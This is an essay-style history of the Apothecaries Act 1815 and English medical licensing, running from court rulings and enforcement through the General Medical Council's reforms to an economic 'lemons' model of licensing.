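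The Act also narrowed the choice of examiners by confining the post to long-standing members of the Society. Holloway calls the resulting court "singularly undistinguished" compared with the College of Surgeons, whose examiners included many of the most eminent surgeons in the country. The Master of the Society explained in the City of London Livery Companies Commission's *Evidences, 1883* that the Society had obtained an amendment in 1874 to open the post to all physicians and surgeons, so that it could elect "a better class of examiners".

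### Would training have improved without the Act?

Several twentieth-century historians credit the Act with creating a system of medical education. Carr-Saunders and Wilson did so in 1933, and Zachary Cope argued in 1956 that the Society's requirements had stimulated the growth of medical schools in London and the provinces. The schools multiplied after 1815 and taught what the Society demanded, and the Society ran its examination conscientiously.

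Holloway replies that the improvement in training after the Act does not show that the Act caused it. He argues that changes in English society would have produced better medical schools anyway, and that the College of Surgeons has at least an equal claim to the credit. As evidence, he notes that 4,395 people sat the apothecaries' examination, which the law required for general practice, between August 1823 and July 1833. Between January 1823 and December 1832, 4,189 sat the College's membership examination, even though surgeons could legally practise without its diploma.

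People wanted the diploma because it carried the signatures of many of London's leading surgeons, and few who claimed any skill in surgery wanted to be without it. The apothecaries' licence had no such prestige. In 1856 one observer noticed that many surgeons who held it had left it out of their entries in the *Medical Directory*, apparently because they were ashamed of it. The voluntary diploma attracted almost as many candidates as the compulsory licence, so students evidently did not need the threat of a £20 penalty to pay for teaching and sit an examination.

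The comparison cannot show that the Act was unnecessary. The two totals include many of the same people, since general practitioners usually held both qualifications, which Loudon says were known together as "College and Hall". Students who had to attend lectures and a hospital for the licence had less extra work to do for the diploma, so the Act may have increased the number who took the College's diploma. There is also no way to observe how England would have developed without the Act. Scotland was outside the Act, but medical corporations in Edinburgh and Glasgow controlled practice in their own districts, so it cannot serve as an example of a country without licensing.

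The Society has a better claim to have improved what candidates studied, which their numbers also don't measure. In 1826 the College of Surgeons required lectures on anatomy, physiology and surgery, two courses of dissection and a year of hospital surgery, but not chemistry, materia medica or the practice of medicine. By 1832 the number of pupils attending physicians' practice at the seven London hospitals had risen from 38 to 326. Growth in student numbers explains only part of this rise, since candidates for the Society's licence had increased less than two and a half times since its first year of examining. The Society published the hospital figures while defending its powers, but the obvious reason for the rise is that it had made such attendance compulsory and the College had not.

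The two bodies also differed over where students could train. In 1826 the College recognised schools of anatomy and surgery only in London, Dublin, Edinburgh, Glasgow and Aberdeen. The Society had already accepted Joseph Jordan's lectures in Manchester in 1821 and the clinical teaching at the Manchester Infirmary in 1824. It recognised some lecturers in Bristol by 1828. By 1831 a student could complete the whole medical course there without living in London, according to *The Centenary of the Foundation of the Bristol Medical School* (1933). In *Licence to Practise and Liberty to Teach Medicine in the English Provinces*, Nixon (1935) describes the College as trying to bring every candidate to London. He says it gave way to Manchester in 1834 because provincial students might otherwise have taken the apothecaries' licence and ignored the College's. Holloway counts the College's stricter inspection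 of schools in its favour, but for a student in Manchester it meant the expense of moving to London.

Nixon told a Manchester audience at a centenary that the provincial schools "owe their whole existence" to the Society. This is an overstatement, since Bristol already had a private school of anatomy in 1744. The Society's rules could also hold a school back. University College London had to cut down an ambitious teaching plan in 1828 to comply with them. In 1851 the Society at first refused to recognise St Mary's Hospital, which had 150 beds and a distinguished staff, because no qualified apothecary lived on the premises.

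Contemporaries also disagreed about who deserved the credit. In its annual report, published in another journal's *Intelligence* in September 1823, the practitioners' association counted the improvement in medical education among its own successes. The 1861 journal article *Medical Students* said London's students had become steadier and more diligent "in spite of the influence of the Apothecaries' Company".

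Loudon, who knew Holloway's work and drew on the Society's records, thinks critics of the Act as a whole were closer to the truth than its admirers, but he finds that the Society administered it efficiently. Penelope Corfield's 2009 essay on the apothecaries likewise rejects the harshest criticism of the professions without returning to the old story of progress. Loudon attributes the rise of the general practitioner to the growing middle class, whose families wanted one doctor for every kind of illness and supplied many of the young men who trained. In his account, many young men would have sought medical training after 1815 even without a licence. Without the Society's regulations, more of them would probably have continued to study mainly anatomy and surgery, and more of those from the provinces would have had to study in London.

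## Whom did the Act keep out of practice?

In law, the Act shut out anyone who had not served five years with an apothecary and passed the Society's examination, even university graduates and members of the College of Surgeons. But the Society prosecuted fewer than seven people a year, and thousands of unqualified people went on treating patients.

### How the courts defined an apothecary

The Act described only one part of an apothecary's work, making up physicians' prescriptions, so judges had to work out the rest. They took about twenty-five years, in a series of cases that Holloway traces.

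The courts began with the duty the Act gave apothecaries, which was to make up physicians' prescriptions. In 1819 a farrier, a man who shod horses and treated their ailments, claimed the exemption for people already in practice. The court turned him down because he had never made up a physician's prescription. Lord Tenterden, the chief justice, applied the same test in 1828. By that reasoning, a newcomer who never made up a physician's prescription should have been outside the Act, which was roughly what *The Lancet* had been arguing.

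In 1833, in a case against a man named Allen, the judges refused to take the reasoning that far. They held that someone who advised patients and then mixed and sold what he had recommended was liable to the penalty even if he could not make up a physician's prescription. So an old practitioner who had never made up prescriptions lost the exemption, but a new one could not use the same fact as a defence.

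Judges kept widening the definition of an apothecary. In 1834 Justice Williams included anyone who prepared medicines he had prescribed himself. In the Lotinga case of 1843, Justice Cresswell applied the term to anyone who claimed to diagnose internal illness from its symptoms and treated it with medicine. That covered nearly everything a general practitioner did, apart from surgery and midwifery. (Holloway also dates the Lotinga case to 1834 in one place, but Cresswell did not become a judge until 1842.)

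Holloway considers *The Lancet*'s narrow reading "both logical and valid" and the judges' reading paradoxical. The judges were inconsistent, but the statute partly supported their reading because it required an examination in the practice of medicine.

The judges were strict about dates too. The exemption protected men in practice on 1 August 1815. A man who could prove only that he had been practising up to 12 July, when the Act received royal assent, was liable.

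Surgeons could not treat medical diseases without a licence from the Society of Apothecaries. In *Allison v Haydon* (1828), a man with the College of Surgeons' certificate sued for the price of medicine he had supplied to a patient with typhus. Chief Justice Best ruled that typhus was a medical case, and the surgeon lost because he had no licence. Under the resulting rule, as Weightman explains in *The Medical Practitioners' Legal Guide* (1870), a surgeon could give medicine to help cure a surgical complaint. But if he took it upon himself to cure a fever, Cresswell said in *Lotinga*, "he steps out of his lawful province". The judge decided whether the disease was medical or surgical, and the jury decided in what capacity the man had acted.

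It could be hard to predict at a bedside whether a disease would count as surgical or medical. A statute of Henry VIII had classed the pestilence, syphilis and other contagious diseases as surgical, so Weightman thought that smallpox was probably both. In a case about dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid, the judge said only that it was not altogether surgical. Midwifery belonged to no branch of medicine, and anyone could practise it.

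The wide definition mattered most outside the big towns. The *Companion to the Newspaper*, a monthly journal, pointed out in 1833 that a country practitioner had to supply drugs because his patients could get them from nobody else. Almost every medical man in England was therefore legally an apothecary. A royal commission on the Scottish universities had estimated in 1831 that the term covered nine-tenths of country practitioners. The Act appeared to regulate only one of the three branches of medicine, but it had become a licensing law for all general practice.

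### Eighty-six prosecutions

Holloway counts 86 people whom the Society prosecuted for unlicensed practice between 1820 and 1832, an average of 6.6 a year across England and Wales.

In a statement of 1844, the Society blamed the procedure. It explained that it could recover the £20 only by an action of debt, which had to wait for the assizes, the periodic sittings of royal judges in each county. Proving a case took several witnesses, and the proceedings were very expensive. Parliament had let physicians complain to a local magistrate about a spoiled prescription, but it provided only this slow remedy for the danger the Act was meant to prevent.

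The Society also had difficulty getting witnesses to testify. It reported in 1833 that people who knew of an unlicensed practitioner often showed "great unwillingness and backwardness" when asked. Many were presumably his patients or neighbours, and some may have been satisfied with his treatment.

The Society depended on complaints to find offenders, and most complaints came from competitors. Burrows, the former examiner, told the parliamentary committee of 1834 that the informants were "necessarily partial, and generally actuated by motives of rivalry and private interest". A licensed man had much more reason to report a well-trained surgeon who was taking his wealthier patients than a village healer whose patients could never have afforded him. The surviving totals do not separate trained defendants from untrained ones, but the reliance on competitors probably meant that many were trained.

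John Davies, a Hertford physician, wrote in 1844 that the law was powerless against bone-setters and "other rural quacks". He doubted that anyone could prove in one case out of five hundred that they had acted as apothecaries within the meaning of the Act. A writer in the *Quarterly Review* had said in 1840 that many men were notoriously practising without the licence, either openly or by evading the law, and that evading it was not difficult.

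Weightman, a barrister, nevertheless wrote that the Society had "actively enforced" the penalty. That is hard to reconcile with 86 cases in thirteen years, unless the Society relied largely on threats. It did send threatening letters to practitioners with Scottish qualifications, telling them to obtain its certificate. Such letters would probably have had more effect on a man with a house, a reputation and respectable patients than on a travelling bone-setter.

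### Counting the unlicensed

The 1851 census gives a rough idea of how many people were practising without qualifications. Holloway compares its totals for England and Wales with the number of qualified practitioners in that year's *Medical Directory*.

| Group in 1851 | Number |
|---|---|
| Physicians in the census | 1,771 |
| Surgeons in the census | 13,470 |
| Druggists in the census | 10,846 |
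| Other medical men in the census | 2,228 |
| Census total | 28,315 |
| Qualified practitioners in the *Medical Directory* | 10,130 |
| Gap, counting druggists | 18,185 |
| Gap, leaving druggists out | 7,339 |

Holloway gives the larger gap and says it is probably too large. It counts every druggist as an unqualified doctor, although many must have done little more than sell medicines, which was lawful. The smaller gap is an underestimate because it leaves out all the druggists who prescribed.

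Both figures have further problems. The *Directory* relied on practitioners to send in their own details, so it probably omitted some qualified men. The census may have counted students, assistants and retired men as surgeons, and it would have missed healers who gave another occupation, such as blacksmith. Some qualified men also lacked the Society's licence. In the mid-1850s about 1,880 men were practising with the London College of Surgeons' diploma alone, and any of them who treated a fever was breaking the Act of 1815.

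Even so, there were clearly thousands of unqualified practitioners, and the Society admitted in 1844 that their number was "very considerable". Holloway concludes that the penalties had no appreciable effect in eliminating them. A count from a single year cannot establish that, because there is no equivalent count from 1815 to compare it with. If druggists are left out, about 58 per cent of the medical people in the census had a qualification, a much higher proportion than Edward Harrison had reported from Lincolnshire in 1805. But better training could explain the difference even if the prosecutions had no effect.

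An unlicensed practitioner had little to fear from the fine. If the Society prosecuted 6.6 people a year out of 7,339, each had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of facing a case in any given year. With a £20 penalty, the expected fine was about fourpence a year. The cheaper of the Society's two certificates cost six guineas, or about 350 years of expected fines, not including the cost of the apprenticeship.

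This calculation is only an illustration. The prosecutions date from 1820 to 1832 but the census dates from 1851, and there were probably fewer unlicensed practitioners in the earlier period. The calculation also assumes that the Society won every case and recovered one penalty each time, and it leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation. Even with half as many offenders, the expected fine would have been under ninepence.

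Unlicensed practitioners also lost the right to sue for their fees, whether or not they were prosecuted. This would have mattered little to a quack who took payment before handing over the medicine, but it was a serious risk for a practitioner who treated a family for months before sending a bill, as surgeons and university graduates commonly did.

### Graduates of the Scottish universities

Doctors who had trained in Scotland suffered most from the apprenticeship rule. Many had settled as general practitioners in the north of England and the Midlands. The Society would examine them only if they had served five years with an apothecary. Few had done so, because Scottish students learned medicine at a university.

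In 1833 practitioners in Manchester petitioned Parliament about this. According to their petition, which Holloway reprints, a man with only a Scottish diploma could not lawfully do any of the following in England or Wales:

- dispense medicine, except in a purely surgical case
- sue for his charges
- work as another practitioner's assistant
- become the apothecary of a hospital or dispensary
- take an apprentice who wanted to qualify for the Society's licence

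The petitioners said that a Scottish diploma required four academic sessions of lectures and a strict examination in medicine, surgery and pharmacy, while a candidate for the Society's licence could finish his lectures in two. They were arguing for their own livelihoods, but the royal commission of 1831 had been just as severe, saying that the Act placed the "monopoly of practice in a class of persons of very inferior education". The commissioners were reporting on the Scottish universities and may have been inclined to favour them. The Society's course was also improving quickly, and by Holloway's own account its regulations of 1835 were comparable to the Scottish curriculum. This weakened the complaint about the Society's standards, but a graduate who had completed the longer Scottish course still could not sit the Society's examination.

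In March 1833, *The Apothecaries' Monopoly*, an article in the weekly magazine The Spectator, observed that the law let a Scottish practitioner perform the most difficult surgical operations but fined him £20 for dispensing a pill. It added that the Society let certain other people practise without legal authority, as a courtesy, but never extended the courtesy to Scottish graduates.

In 1833 a Scottish physician named Collins appealed against his conviction for practising as an apothecary, and the judges held that a diploma from a Scottish university did not exempt him. The Society sent its threatening letters after this decision.

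A Scottish graduate could not safely give up dispensing and call himself a physician, either. In June 1834 The Spectator reported that a Dr Collins, possibly the same man, had sued someone named Carnegie for calling him an impostor. Carnegie argued that Collins held a diploma only from the University of St Andrews and so was not entitled to practise as a physician in England, and the court agreed. An experienced doctor with a Scottish degree could therefore be unable to practise lawfully in England as either an apothecary or a physician.

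In another petition, 54 physicians and surgeons from Aberdeen objected to the large fee and menial work that an apprenticeship involved. They thought the Act sacrificed the interests of trainees to those of existing practitioners.

Some members of Parliament sympathised with these complaints. On 17 June 1833 the House of Commons received a petition from practitioners in Hull who wanted the Act repealed. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Mr Lamb, the minister in charge of a bill to amend the Act, called the existing system "a very injurious monopoly". He said that apprentices under ignorant masters learned only bad Latin. Other members were more cautious. Mr Hawes argued that the rich could afford the best advice, but the poor needed protection from ignorant practitioners. Mr Baldwin complained that Lamb's bill would help the graduates of two or three Scottish universities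 and do nothing for members of the English and Irish colleges.

Scottish graduates did not gain the right to practise medicine throughout the country until the Medical Act of 1858. It is unclear how many the 1815 Act kept out of England altogether. The Manchester petition is evidence that some were working there in 1833, but they had no legal right to their fees, and a rival could report them at any time.

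### Surgeons without the licence

The College of Surgeons' diploma no longer entitled new members to dispense medicines. A surgeon who wanted to be a general practitioner therefore had to pass two examinations, set by different bodies, and pay fees to both.

The law demanded only the apothecary's half of this training. A man could enter general practice with the Society's licence but not the College's diploma, and so without being examined in surgery. *Medical Reform* said in 1840 that a "very considerable" proportion of those who had entered general practice since 1815 had done so. Outside London, they could legally set bones and amputate limbs, because no law stopped unqualified people from practising surgery there. But a surgeon who held the College's diploma and not the Society's licence could not legally treat a patient for typhus.

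In 1825 Parliament had tried a partial remedy, a short Act that allowed the Society to examine men who had been apprenticed to surgeons who were not its licentiates. According to The Spectator, the Act expired after a year, and Parliament had not renewed it by 1833.

G. J. Guthrie, the president of the College of Surgeons, complained that the Society treated highly qualified physicians and surgeons "like toads under a harrow". He accused it of ruining such men for making up a pill that a patient needed after an operation, when its own members could perform the operation and supply the pill with impunity. He was right about the Society's members but wrong about the law on surgeons, because the courts accepted that surgeons could give medicine as part of surgical treatment. However, surgery alone rarely provided a living, and the Act barred surgeons from the medical cases that made up most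 of a general practitioner's work.

Most surgeons who wanted that work obtained both qualifications. The Act added expense and required five years with a master, but it did not end their careers. Men who had trained entirely in hospitals fared worse if they discovered the rule too late to serve an apprenticeship.

### Women after Elizabeth Garrett

The Act of 1815 did not mention women. Its licensing clause, which *Remarks on the Apothecaries' Act* printed in January 1816, required the examiners to test "all person or persons applying to them". Fifty years later Elizabeth Garrett, the daughter of a wealthy London merchant, relied on the Society apparently having no power to refuse her.

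Garrett began studying medicine in 1860. The College of Physicians rejected her application in May 1864, after its solicitors advised that its charter barred it from examining women. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Women practising physic*, the charter of the Society of Apothecaries was less definite, and Garrett threatened legal action to make it examine her. The Society gave way, and she received its licence in 1865.

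She had needed money as well as determination. "Medical Women", an 1877 article in *The Nineteenth Century* on the women's campaign, describes how she attended some classes alongside men and paid recognised teachers for private lessons in the subjects the schools barred her from. A private course could cost fifty guineas, while a man paid three or four for the ordinary class.

The Society then closed the route by forbidding students to receive any part of their medical education privately. Some of the public classes would not admit women, as everyone involved knew, so the rule excluded women without mentioning them. The Society kept out candidates it did not want by using the same discretion over medical education that had let it add lectures and hospital practice to the course.

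In November 1867 the Spectator reported that a Mrs Thorne had unsuccessfully asked the Society to admit her to its examinations. The magazine could not see what legal power the Society had to stop examining women, and called the Society's conduct "very discreditable". The magazine had heard that Garrett was doing enormous good among poor women who would never have consulted a man.

Closing the Society's examination mattered more because the Medical Act of 1858 had set up a national register. An unregistered doctor could not recover her fees in court, hold a public medical post or sign a valid medical certificate. To register, she needed a qualification from one of nineteen British and Irish bodies, and Garrett had found only one that would examine her. Elizabeth Blackwell, the only woman already on the register, had been admitted under an exception for people with foreign degrees who were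 practising in Britain before October 1858.

In 1875 the General Medical Council, which kept the register, advised the government that medicine presented "special difficulties" for women, but it was not prepared to say they ought to be excluded. The following year Parliament passed an Act that allowed all nineteen bodies to examine women but required none to. The King and Queen's College of Physicians in Ireland was the first to use it. The Nineteenth Century names five women who joined the register through that college between January and May 1877, all with medical degrees from Switzerland. They were the first women to follow Garrett, after twelve years.

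### The druggists' freedom to prescribe

Chemists and druggists, whose competition had started the campaign for the Act, were free of nearly all these restrictions. In November 1815, three months after the licensing rules took effect, a London surgeon and apothecary complained to a medical journal that druggists were still doing the work of "the surgeon, the apothecary, and even the midwife". His letter, *Remarks on the Apothecaries' Act*, says that they prescribed in their shops and regularly visited patients at home. Some had no medical education beyond what they had picked up behind the counter or read in a popular herbal. He asked whether the exemption clause could protect them.

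The journal's editor expected the Act to stop druggists from making home visits, but admitted that parts of it were obscure. The clause preserved the druggists' trade as it was before the Act, and that trade arguably included the visiting and prescribing many of them already did.

For more than twenty-five years the Society left the chemists and druggists alone. The Manchester petitioners of 1833 complained that a druggist with no medical education could prescribe and dispense with impunity, while a man who had studied for four years risked a £20 penalty for a single pill. *The Spectator* described boys of twelve or fourteen making up medicines in druggists' shops every hour of the day. In 1840 *Medical Reform* called the chemists and druggists "precisely what the apothecaries originally were". In the census of 1851 they outnumbered all the qualified practitioners in the *Medical Directory*.

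The courts finally set a limit in 1841, when they convicted a chemist named Greenough of attending the sick and giving them medicine. The decision dealt with druggists who went out to treat patients, but did not settle the more common case of a customer who came into the shop, described a complaint and asked what to take for it. According to Holloway, another thirty-five years passed before a court held that a chemist who recommended a remedy in this way, then made it up and sold it, was practising as an apothecary.

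## What replaced the Act, and did the profession keep governing itself?

Parliament replaced the 1815 Act gradually. In 1858 it created a national medical register and a council to supervise the Society and the other licensing bodies, but it left the old Act in force. The last parts of the Act survived until 1989. Doctors ran the new council for more than a century. They lost control of it in the 2000s, after inquiries into the deaths of babies at a Bristol hospital and the murders by Harold Shipman, a general practitioner.

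### One register for nineteen licensing bodies

The *Medical Act 1858* had a more modest aim than the Act of 1815. It was meant to let people who needed treatment "distinguish qualified from unqualified Practitioners". Each year a registrar published an alphabetical list of practitioners with their addresses and qualifications. Anyone with a recognised qualification could join the list for a fee of up to £5.

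A registered doctor could practise anywhere in the Queen's dominions and sue for payment for advice and visits as well as medicines. Only registered doctors could hold medical posts in the armed forces, prisons, workhouses, asylums and hospitals, though hospitals funded entirely by voluntary contributions could still appoint anyone.

The Act punished people who falsely called themselves physicians, surgeons, general practitioners or apothecaries, or implied that they were on the register, but unregistered people could still treat patients. It protected titles and reserved some jobs for registered practitioners, and British law on doctors still mostly works this way.

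The new penalty was also easier to enforce, because magistrates could impose a fine of up to £20 for a false title without the case having to wait for the assizes. The fines went towards the cost of the register, not to informers, and the treasurers had to publish their accounts and lay them before Parliament.

The Scottish graduates' main grievance disappeared because their degrees now counted throughout the country. Other faults remained. A man needed only one qualification, so he could register on a surgical diploma without ever being examined in medicine. Chemists and druggists kept their exemption. The grandfathering also continued. Anyone who had practised medicine in England before 1 August 1815, and who would by then have been well over sixty, could register by signing a declaration.

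The Act also created the General Council of Medical Education and Registration, now the General Medical Council (GMC). The licensing bodies and universities chose seventeen members, including one from the Society of Apothecaries. The Crown nominated six more, and the Council elected a president. The Council could demand details of any body's courses and send someone to watch the examinations. If it found them inadequate, it could only report this to the Privy Council, the group of ministers and advisers through which the Crown acts. The Privy Council could then stop the qualification from counting towards registration. Any such report would have had to come from a Council whose members mostly represented the bodies that ran the examinations.

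### The later life of the apothecaries' licence

The Society kept its examination but now faced competition for general practitioners. In 1861 the College of Physicians planned a new class of licentiates who could dispense medicines, which its by-laws had forbidden. The Society asked a judge, Vice-Chancellor Sir William Page Wood, to stop the plan. According to *Medical Gossip*, a journal column published that July, the Society argued that the plan invaded its rights under the 1815 Act, endangered the public and would damage the College's dignity.

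Wood refused, holding that neither Act prevented the College from changing its by-laws. He did not decide whether its new licentiates could dispense without the Society's certificate, but said that at worst they might have to obtain one. The Society had failed to keep a rival out of general practice, although its £20 penalty remained law.

The Society of Apothecaries still required an apprenticeship in the early 1870s. A medical school calendar for 1872–73, digitised by King's Collections, gives the Society's minimum as five years' "Apprenticeship or Pupilage". Candidates also had to pass a test of general education before starting their professional studies. Hansard records that Sir John Lubbock introduced a bill to amend the 1815 Act in April 1874. The resulting Act let the Society appoint outside examiners and probably also ended the compulsory apprenticeship.

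The Medical Act of 1886 required new doctors to pass an examination in surgery too. The Society of Apothecaries added surgery to its examination, and in 1907 Parliament renamed the qualification the Licence in Medicine and Surgery, according to the Society's *Family History*.

The *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1976* repealed much of what was left of the Act of 1815, including the physicians' clause about prescriptions, the penalty for unlicensed practice and the bar on suing for charges. Parliament repealed the rest in November 1989. The licence continued after the repeal because it still led to registration. In 1993 the Society of Apothecaries joined five Royal Colleges in a single examining board for people who had not qualified through a university. The Society awarded its last licence in 2003, and the board closed in 2007.

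### A council of doctors

Under the 1858 Act, the Council could strike off a doctor who had a criminal conviction or whom it judged guilty of "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect". It could not strike a doctor off for following an unorthodox theory of medicine, a rule that protected homeopaths. Parliament did not define infamous conduct. In 1894 the Court of Appeal considered the case of Thomas Allinson, a doctor whom the Council had struck off after he advertised his services, and took the phrase to mean conduct that reputable and competent doctors would reasonably regard as disgraceful. So doctors set the standard and also decided who had broken it.

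For much of the next century the Council focused on doctors who advertised, had sexual relationships with patients, or lent their names to unqualified practitioners. These offences harmed the profession's reputation, and some also harmed patients. But the Council had no proper procedure for dealing with incompetent doctors until 1997, when an Act of 1995 took effect.

Accused doctors also had few protections. According to the Health Foundation, a health charity, the Medical Act 1950 later set up a disciplinary committee and gave doctors a right of appeal. The Act also introduced compulsory training after qualification.

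People who were not doctors had almost no say, and the first of them joined the Council in 1926. Doctors had elected a few of the Council's members since 1886, but around 1970 many doctors refused to pay a new annual fee because they felt the Council did not represent them. The government appointed a committee of inquiry led by Alec Merrison, a physicist. Its 1975 report described regulation as a contract in which the public trusted the profession and the profession guaranteed its members' competence. Parliament responded in 1978 by giving elected doctors a majority on the Council. The profession's formal control peaked then and began to collapse twenty years later.

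### Bristol and Shipman

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, a professor of law, estimated in its 2001 report that 30 to 35 more children under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, had collected figures and raised concerns from 1990. The surgeons attributed their results to unusually sick patients and to the time it takes to learn a difficult operation.

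Kennedy's inquiry found that nobody was clearly responsible for checking the quality of the unit's work. The hospital, the Department of Health and the profession's own bodies could each assume that someone else was doing it. The GMC reached its decision only in 1998, when it struck off one surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor, and restricted another surgeon's practice. Kennedy recommended regular checks on every doctor's fitness to practise and a new body to oversee the regulators.

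In January 2000 a jury convicted Shipman, who practised in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering fifteen of his patients. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into his crimes, eventually put the number of victims at about 250. The GMC had known of him since 1976, when he was convicted of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. It held no hearing, sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising.

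In her fifth report, in 2004, Smith concluded that the Council had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. She thought members elected by doctors would find it hard to do otherwise, and she wanted to end their majority. She also criticised the Council's plan for regular checks because it relied on appraisals that would not seriously test whether a doctor was competent.

It is less clear that a stricter Council would have caught Shipman. His patients liked him, his victims were mostly elderly, and he certified their deaths himself. Smith devoted separate reports to death certification and the control of drugs, where different rules might have exposed him sooner. Her evidence against the Council also came from its handling of many other doctors, so it is more persuasive than the Shipman case alone.

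### How doctors lost their majority

The government and Parliament made most of the resulting changes within ten years.

| Year | New arrangement | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | An oversight body can take disciplinary decisions to court if it thinks them too lenient | Only the doctor could appeal |
| 2008 | The Council must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard | The criminal standard of proof |
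| 2009 | 24 appointed members, half of them lay | 35 members, 19 of whom doctors had elected |
| 2012 | A tribunal service hears disciplinary cases | Panels that the Council ran directly |
| 2012 | Doctors must renew their licence to practise every five years | No regular check after qualification |

The Council has since shrunk to twelve members, still half of them lay. The oversight body is now the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which reviews the performance of ten health and care regulators.

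The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, opposed the civil standard of proof, arguing that a doctor who could lose his livelihood deserved the stronger protection of the criminal standard. The tribunal service is only partly independent because it remains part of the GMC, which funds it. Parliament had legislated in 2008 for a wholly separate body, but the government elected in 2010 abandoned the plan.

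The five-yearly check is called revalidation. A doctor has an appraisal every year and collects evidence of her work, including feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, usually at the same organisation, then advises the GMC whether to renew her licence.

There is little evidence that revalidation has made doctors better. Julian Archer and colleagues evaluated it for the GMC and reported in 2018 that it had made annual appraisal routine. But fewer than half of the doctors they surveyed said their latest appraisal had led them to change anything about their practice, behaviour or learning. The survey relied on doctors' own accounts and could not show whether any changes helped patients.

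In *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (2019), Nils Gutacker and colleagues followed about 19,000 senior hospital doctors in England from 2008 to 2015. After revalidation began, those who had not yet completed it stopped working in National Health Service hospitals at more than twice the earlier rate. If the scheme had been removing poor doctors, the patients of those who left should have had worse results, but the researchers found no significant difference in death rates within thirty days. Death rates are a crude measure of a doctor's skill, so some of those who left may still have been unfit. Even so, revalidation seems to have led some competent doctors to leave the health service.

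### The unfinished reform of 2026

In March 2026 the government proposed to replace most of the Medical Act 1983, which governs the GMC today. The proposal, set out in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), would let the GMC change its registration requirements without a long parliamentary process. The Society's examiners never had that freedom over the apprenticeship requirement. The GMC (2026) supported the change, calling the current law complex and inflexible.

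The draft order would balance this freedom with outside control:

- The PSA could demand information from the GMC and ask the High Court to enforce the demand.
- The Privy Council would keep its power to direct the GMC if it failed to do its job, and to act in its place if it ignored the direction. It could not add or remove a doctor's name.
- The GMC would have to set its fees so that, as far as practicable, they did not exceed its costs.

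The most disputed proposal concerns the GMC's power, held since 2015, to appeal to the courts when it thinks its own tribunal service has been too lenient. It used this power against Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of gross negligence manslaughter after six-year-old Jack Adcock died. The tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

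Many doctors were furious, and a government review by Sir Norman Williams recommended in 2018 that the GMC should lose its right of appeal. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reports that the Department of Health and Social Care had promised to make progress on the legislation by the end of 2023. In 2026, after a review by Lord Mann into how regulators handle antisemitism and other racism, the government instead proposed to keep the right, calling it a "robust check" on outcomes. According to the Clinical Services Journal's *Coalition formed to oppose GMC's right of appeal*, the GMC could also appeal against interim decisions under the proposal, and thirteen medical organisations united to object.

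The BMA threatened legal action, saying the government had misrepresented Mann's recommendations. In July the BMA (2026) announced that ministers had agreed to consult again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December and closes on 11 February 2027. The government will therefore miss its target of putting the legislation before Parliament in 2026, which a minister had given the House of Lords in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *General Medical Council*, 2025).

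### The case for expert judgement

The BMA wants only the PSA, an outside body, to have a right to appeal against tribunal decisions, so it isn't asking for a return to self-government. Doctors mostly defend the idea that people who understand clinical work should judge it. A surgeon's death rate means little to someone who cannot tell how ill the patients were, and a decision on an understaffed ward can look much worse afterwards than it did at the time. The tribunal in the Bawa-Garba case heard about failings across the hospital before it chose a suspension. The Court of Appeal held that judges should be slow to overturn that kind of assessment by a specialist tribunal.

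This is a good argument for having doctors sit on a tribunal alongside lay members, as they still do, but a weaker one for leaving doctors in sole charge. At Bristol, expertise allowed Bolsin to recognise the problem, but it also gave the surgeons plausible explanations for it. For most of its history the GMC had the knowledge to judge poor care but little reason to look for it, since doctors funded the council and held most of its seats. It began to change before Parliament forced it to, but only after Bristol had become a public scandal.

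Nobody has shown how many patients the new arrangements have saved, and people outside the profession make mistakes too. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a general practitioner in Hyde, told the coroner that a worrying number of Shipman's patients were dying. The police closed their investigation within a month without checking whether Shipman had a criminal record or asking the GMC about him, and he killed three more people before his arrest.

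## Does licensing an occupation protect the public?

Doctors kept control of their own discipline for so long partly because patients cannot judge medical care. Economists have worked out how far such ignorance justifies licensing and tested the argument on occupations from midwifery to home repairs. For most of these occupations, the results are discouraging for licensing, but the best study of a dangerous occupation found that licensing saved lives.

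### Good and bad apothecaries

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof explained how buyers' ignorance can drive good sellers out of business. His main example was used cars, the bad ones being called "lemons". The seller knows whether his car is a lemon but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars are unwilling to sell at that price, so most of the cars left on the market are lemons.

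The same thing could happen to a town's apothecaries. Suppose half of them give a treatment that is worth £10 to the patient and costs £7 to provide. The other half give one that is worth £2 and costs £1. A patient who cannot tell them apart will pay at most £6, the average value. At that price the good apothecaries lose £1 on every treatment, so they leave. Once patients learn that only the bad ones remain, they will pay no more than £2. Good treatment disappears, although patients would have paid more for it than it cost.

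Now suppose that Parliament requires a licence and the examiners fail every bad apothecary. Patients will pay up to £10 again, so the good apothecaries will return. But they have to recover the cost of their apprenticeship, lectures and fees from what they charge. If this adds more than £3 to the cost of each treatment, the total exceeds £10 and the licence drives out the good apothecaries as well.

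| Situation | Who practises | Gain from each treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can judge quality | Both kinds | £3 from the good, £1 from the bad |
| Patients cannot judge, no licence | Only the bad | £1 |
| Licence adds £1 to the cost of a treatment | Only the good | £2 |
| Licence adds £2.50 | Only the good | 50p |
| Licence adds £4 | Nobody, lawfully | None |

The gain from a treatment is its value to the patient minus the full cost of providing it. The price determines how the patient and apothecary share that gain. If the number of treatments stays the same, a licence that adds between £2 and £3 to the cost of a treatment keeps good apothecaries in business but leaves the town worse off than having no licence.

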